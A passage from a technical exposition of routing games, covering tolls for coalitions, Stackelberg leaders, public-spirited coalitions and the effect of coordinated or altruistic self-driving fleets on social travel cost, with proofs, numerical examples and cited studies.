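$$\min \sum_a \Bigl[c_a(h_a)\,x_a + \tfrac12\,c_a'(h_a)\sum_k (x_a^k)^2\Bigr] \quad \text{with } x_a \le h_a \text{ on every road}.$$

Without the limits $h_a$, this is the programme that divides known road totals among coalitions. Each limit has a multiplier $\tau_a$, the rate at which the minimum would fall if the limit were relaxed. At the minimum, each coalition uses only routes on which the sum of $c_a(h_a) + x_a^k c_a'(h_a) + \tau_a$ is lowest, so $\tau_a$ acts as a toll. This toll is the same for everybody because the limit applies to the road's total traffic. If costs are strictly increasing, every road carries exactly $h_a$, since otherwise the social cost would be below its optimal value.

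Suppose one coalition controls half the traffic on the two roads and the other half travel as individuals. A toll of 4.5 on road 2 alone is enough. Both roads then cost an individual 10.5, so individuals are willing to take either. The coalition sends 10/11 of its members by road 1, which makes its marginal cost 10.95 on both roads. Individuals make up the rest of the traffic on each road.

In the network with a shared road and private roads of cost 1.9 and 2.8, a toll on the shared road alone cannot achieve the optimum. The toll must be at least 0.9 to keep the individuals off the shared road, but any toll above 0.8 drives away part of the coalition. The authority can instead charge 0.9 on the shared road and 0.1 on the coalition's private road, which lowers the social cost from 3.89 to its optimum of 2.90.

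Such tolls make the optimum an equilibrium, but if a game has several equilibria, traffic may settle at a different one. Swamy cites a proof by Caragiannis and colleagues that optimal tolls may not exist for indivisible players, even on parallel roads with linear costs.

Finding exact tolls requires knowing the coalitions' sizes and endpoints. Cominetti and colleagues propose a rougher rule that uses only the optimal traffic $y$: charge everyone a fixed fraction of $y_a c_a'(y_a)$. For affine costs the best fraction is a half. If $\alpha$ is the slope of a road's cost, the toll is $\tfrac12\alpha y_a$, and it adds $\tfrac12\alpha y_a(y_a - x_a)$ to the bracket in the earlier proof of the 3/2 bound. The bracket becomes

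$$\alpha\bigl(\tfrac12 x_a y_a - \tfrac14 y_a^2\bigr) \;\le\; \tfrac14\,\alpha x_a^2,$$

so the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, as it is for individuals without tolls. For quadratic costs the rule lowers their bound from 2.56 to 2. For cubic costs, where the best fraction is a third, it gives 4.53, compared with the sharp value of 5.06 without tolls.

On the two roads, this rule again gives tolls of 0.25 and 2.5, which bring two equal coalitions to the optimum. The tolls also lower the average travel cost from 8.82 to 8.42 when there is one coalition of half the travellers, and from 10.09 to 8.71 when all travellers choose routes individually.

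### Committing before others choose

A Stackelberg coalition commits to its routes first, and individuals then settle into a Wardrop equilibrium around its traffic. The coalition anticipates their response and chooses the routes that minimize its own total cost. Correa and Stier-Moses argue in *Stackelberg Routing in Atomic Network Games* that this model may describe a large player better than a Nash equilibrium does, since a large player can predict how small ones will react.

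Committing first removes the loss that a coalition suffers in the shared-road network. Suppose it sends $s$ of its one unit of traffic by the shared road. If $s$ is at least 0.9, individuals fill the road until it costs 1.9, so the coalition's total cost is

$$1.9\,s + 2.8\,(1-s).$$

This is lowest at $s = 1$, where the coalition's cost is 1.90, compared with 1.99 at the Nash equilibrium. If $s$ is below 0.9, all the individuals take the shared road, and the coalition's cost is more than 1.99. The coalition therefore keeps all its traffic on the shared road, and the social cost returns to its Wardrop value of 3.80. This is far above the optimum because the coalition has no reason to keep individuals off the shared road.

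The commitment has to be credible. Once the individuals have settled, the coalition could gain slightly by moving 0.05 of its traffic to its private road. If the individuals expected that move, more of them would take the shared road. The coalition also needs good forecasts, because a fleet operator can lead in this way only if it can predict where human drivers will settle (*Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games. Part I*, 2025).

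If costs are strictly increasing, a coalition that moves before individuals react never does worse than at a Nash equilibrium, because it can commit to its Nash routes. But it may gain nothing by moving first. For example, a coalition of half the travellers on the two roads still sends 3/11 of all traffic by road 1, because the individuals are already all on road 2 and no other reaction of theirs would be better for the coalition.

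A coalition facing another of the same size gains as much by committing first as by splitting into two quarters. The leader sends only 1/22 of all traffic by road 1 instead of 2/11, and the other coalition responds by increasing its traffic there from 2/11 to 1/4. The leader gains, but the overall average worsens, rising from 8.45 to 8.71.

### A coalition that minimises everybody's cost

Now suppose a coalition chooses its routes to minimise the social cost, taking the individuals' routes as given. Like the altruistic drivers earlier, it counts the delay to all traffic. If it contains half the travellers on the two roads, it reaches the optimum by sending every member by road 1. Each member then has a delay of 10.5, and each individual has a delay of 6.

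| Coalition size | Members' cost | Individuals' cost | Overall average | Overall average with a self-interested coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.10 | 10.00 | 10.01 | 10.09 |
| 0.25 | 10.25 | 8.50 | 8.94 | 9.53 |
| 0.40 | 10.40 | 7.00 | 8.36 | 9.07 |
| 0.50 | 10.50 | 6.00 | 8.25 | 8.82 |

This coalition needs only half the travellers to reach the optimum, whereas a self-interested one would have to include everyone. But whenever it changes the traffic, its members do worse than at the Wardrop equilibrium. Taking turns within the coalition cannot help them, because they are all on road 1. Membership would have to rotate, so that each traveller belonged to the coalition on half of all days and averaged 8.25. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) proposes a cyclical scheme of this kind for self-driving vehicles that comply with assigned routes.

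Such a coalition can also be a leader, choosing its routes before the individuals do. On parallel roads, Roughgarden's strategy starts from the optimal traffic and fills the roads with the highest cost first, since individuals are least likely to choose them. If the leader has a share $\alpha$ of the traffic, the social cost is at most $1/\alpha$ times the optimum, however steeply costs rise with traffic. Correa and Stier-Moses give a short proof. The roads the leader uses end up with no more than their optimal traffic, so the leader's total cost is at most the optimal social cost. The individuals could have divided themselves among the roads in the same proportions as the leader, so their total cost is at most $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the leader's. Adding the two costs gives at most $1/\alpha$ times the optimum.

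Swamy improves the bound on parallel roads to $\alpha + (1-\alpha)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the price of anarchy for individuals with the same class of costs. For affine costs and a leader with half the traffic, this is 7/6. On series-parallel networks he proves a bound of $1 + 1/\alpha$ for any costs. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer showed that, for any $\alpha$ below 1, no strategy for the leader can guarantee a bound that depends only on $\alpha$ on all networks.

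### Leaders facing other coalitions

Harks studied public-spirited leaders whose followers are coalitions instead of individuals. For parallel roads with one coalition as the follower, he found an easily computed strategy that always produces the optimum.

The two-road example shows how this is possible. A leader with half the traffic sends 5/11 of all traffic by road 1 and 1/22 by road 2. Road 2's cost rises with traffic ten times as fast as road 1's, so an extra follower vehicle adds the same total delay, 5/11, to the leader's traffic on either road. The follower ignores this delay, but its choice is not distorted because the delay is the same on both roads. It sends 1/22 of all traffic by road 1 and the rest of its share by road 2, which brings the total flows to the optimum. The leader's split makes the toll $(x_a - x_a^k)c_a'$ equal on both roads, so there is no need to collect it. The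 leader's average cost is 10.09 and the follower's is 6.41.

On general networks, Harks considered a simpler strategy, in which the leader sends a share $\alpha$ of the optimal traffic $y_a$ along every road. With a single coalition as the follower, the social cost is at most $1 + \alpha$ times the optimum. One can prove this by comparing what each side pays with the optimal social cost $C$:

- The follower could complete the optimal pattern, so it pays at most $(1-\alpha)C$.
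- On roads with no more than their optimal traffic, the leader pays at most $\alpha C$.
- On the other roads, the follower has more than $(1-\alpha)y_a$ while the leader has $\alpha y_a$. The leader therefore pays at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times what the follower pays, which is again at most $\alpha C$.

The bound is far from exact when the leader is large, because a leader with all the traffic reaches the optimum. On the two roads, a leader with half the traffic who follows this strategy brings the average cost to 8.37, which is 1.4 per cent above the optimum. If the followers are several coalitions and costs are affine, Harks's bound falls smoothly from 3/2 for a leader with no traffic to 1 for a leader with all of it.

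### When good intentions raise the social cost

A coalition that tries to minimise the social cost can raise it if it does not foresee how individuals will react. In the version of the shared-road network with private roads of cost 1.41 and 1.83, the social cost at the Wardrop equilibrium is 2.82. If the second group forms such a coalition, it moves some of its traffic off the crowded shared road, individuals take its place, and the coalition moves more. In the end, all the individuals are on the shared road, at a cost of 1, and the whole coalition is on its private road, at a cost of 1.83, which raises the social cost to 2.83. A coalition that committed first would have stayed on the shared road.

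Yi and Wei proved that central control of altruistic self-driving vehicles does not solve this problem. If travel times are convex, the social cost is a convex function of the altruistic vehicles' traffic. So when no single vehicle can lower the cost by changing its route, no joint rerouting can either, as long as the human drivers keep their routes. A controller that chooses at the same time as the drivers therefore reaches the same equilibria as the separate vehicles. The theorem does not cover the different game in which the controller moves first.

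For travel times of the form $kx^n + b$, with the same $n$ on every road, Yi and Wei give conditions for each possible effect of altruists on the social cost. The social cost cannot rise if no route has more human drivers than before the altruists arrived. Yi and Wei show that this is always possible on sets of parallel roads joined end to end. The social cost stays the same if all routes take equally long when empty, because altruists and human drivers then rank the routes the same way. They also derive a test for whether a small number of altruists will raise the social cost.

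In one of their examples, a direct road with travel time $x + 18.3$ bypasses a Braess network on which journeys take 13.89. An altruist who takes the direct road adds 4.41 to her own journey. She would save the others 4.89 in total if they kept their routes, but after they reroute she saves them only 4.38. The social cost therefore rises until altruists make up about 5 per cent of the traffic, although by my calculation from the example's travel times it rises by only about 0.1 per cent.

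Yi and Wei also cite Hill and Brown, who found series-parallel networks on which any number of altruists raises the social cost. Self-interested coalitions with common endpoints never raise it on these networks.

### Vehicle fleets

Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, ask how large a self-interested fleet must be to affect traffic between two points. They prove that if a fleet of some size uses only routes that individual drivers also use, every smaller fleet leaves the total traffic on each road at its Wardrop level. This is because, if the same proportion of the fleet's vehicles on every route become individuals, road totals and travel costs stay the same, so the individuals are still on lowest-cost routes. The smaller fleet's marginal cost on each route is a weighted average of the travel cost and the old marginal cost.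 Both are lowest on the routes the fleet uses, so it has no reason to change routes either.

In their example with three parallel roads, the fleet has no effect until it makes up about a quarter of the traffic. Beyond that, the price of anarchy falls or stays level as the fleet grows. They prove this pattern for parallel roads under conditions on the costs. The pattern also appeared in a numerical example with seven roads and four routes, but whether it holds in general is an open question.

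Fleets that serve everyone can also need to reach a certain share of traffic before they reduce the social cost. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models lane choice at a bottleneck, where altruistic self-driving vehicles commit first and human drivers respond. In a numerical example, the social cost stays flat until about 60 per cent of vehicles are self-driving, then falls to its optimum at about 70 per cent. Below the threshold, human drivers use the room that the altruistic vehicles make, which cancels the benefit.

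*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulates individual vehicles on the street networks of Ingolstadt, Germany (1,035 vehicles) and Provins, France (523 vehicles). Human drivers first spent 300 simulated days learning which of four routes to take. Self-driving vehicles then replaced some of them and learned their own routes over 10,000 days, each separately and without central routing. Some minimised only their own travel time, while others also gave some weight to the delay they caused. The researchers measured that delay by running the day again without the vehicle.

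With 40 per cent of vehicles self-driving in Ingolstadt, travel times changed as follows from their level before the replacement.

| | Selfish self-driving vehicles | Weight of 0.1 on others' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.66% longer | 1.06% longer |
| Self-driving vehicles | 3.74% shorter | 3.79% shorter |
| All vehicles | 0.50% shorter | 0.88% shorter |

The benefit to human drivers is about three times the standard deviation between runs. The self-driving vehicles' extra gain of 0.05 points is much too small to distinguish from chance, but they do not appear to lose by taking human drivers into account.

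Larger weights increased total travel time, which is surprising. With a weight of 1, a vehicle's reward improves exactly when its choice of route lowers the total, so the objective is unlikely to be the cause. More likely, hundreds of vehicles learning at once fail to find a good combination of routes. The simulation also fixed the human drivers' habits once the self-driving vehicles arrived, so those drivers could not react in the way that cancels a coalition's efforts in the static model.

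Measuring every vehicle's delay took about 4.1 million extra simulations, so Psarou and colleagues also tried giving the social weight only to the vehicles whose routes mattered most. Giving it to the most influential 40 per cent of self-driving vehicles kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers and needed about 40 per cent fewer simulations. When only the top 10 per cent took others into account, their journeys were 0.18 per cent longer than before the replacement, while those of the other self-driving vehicles were 4.21 per cent shorter.
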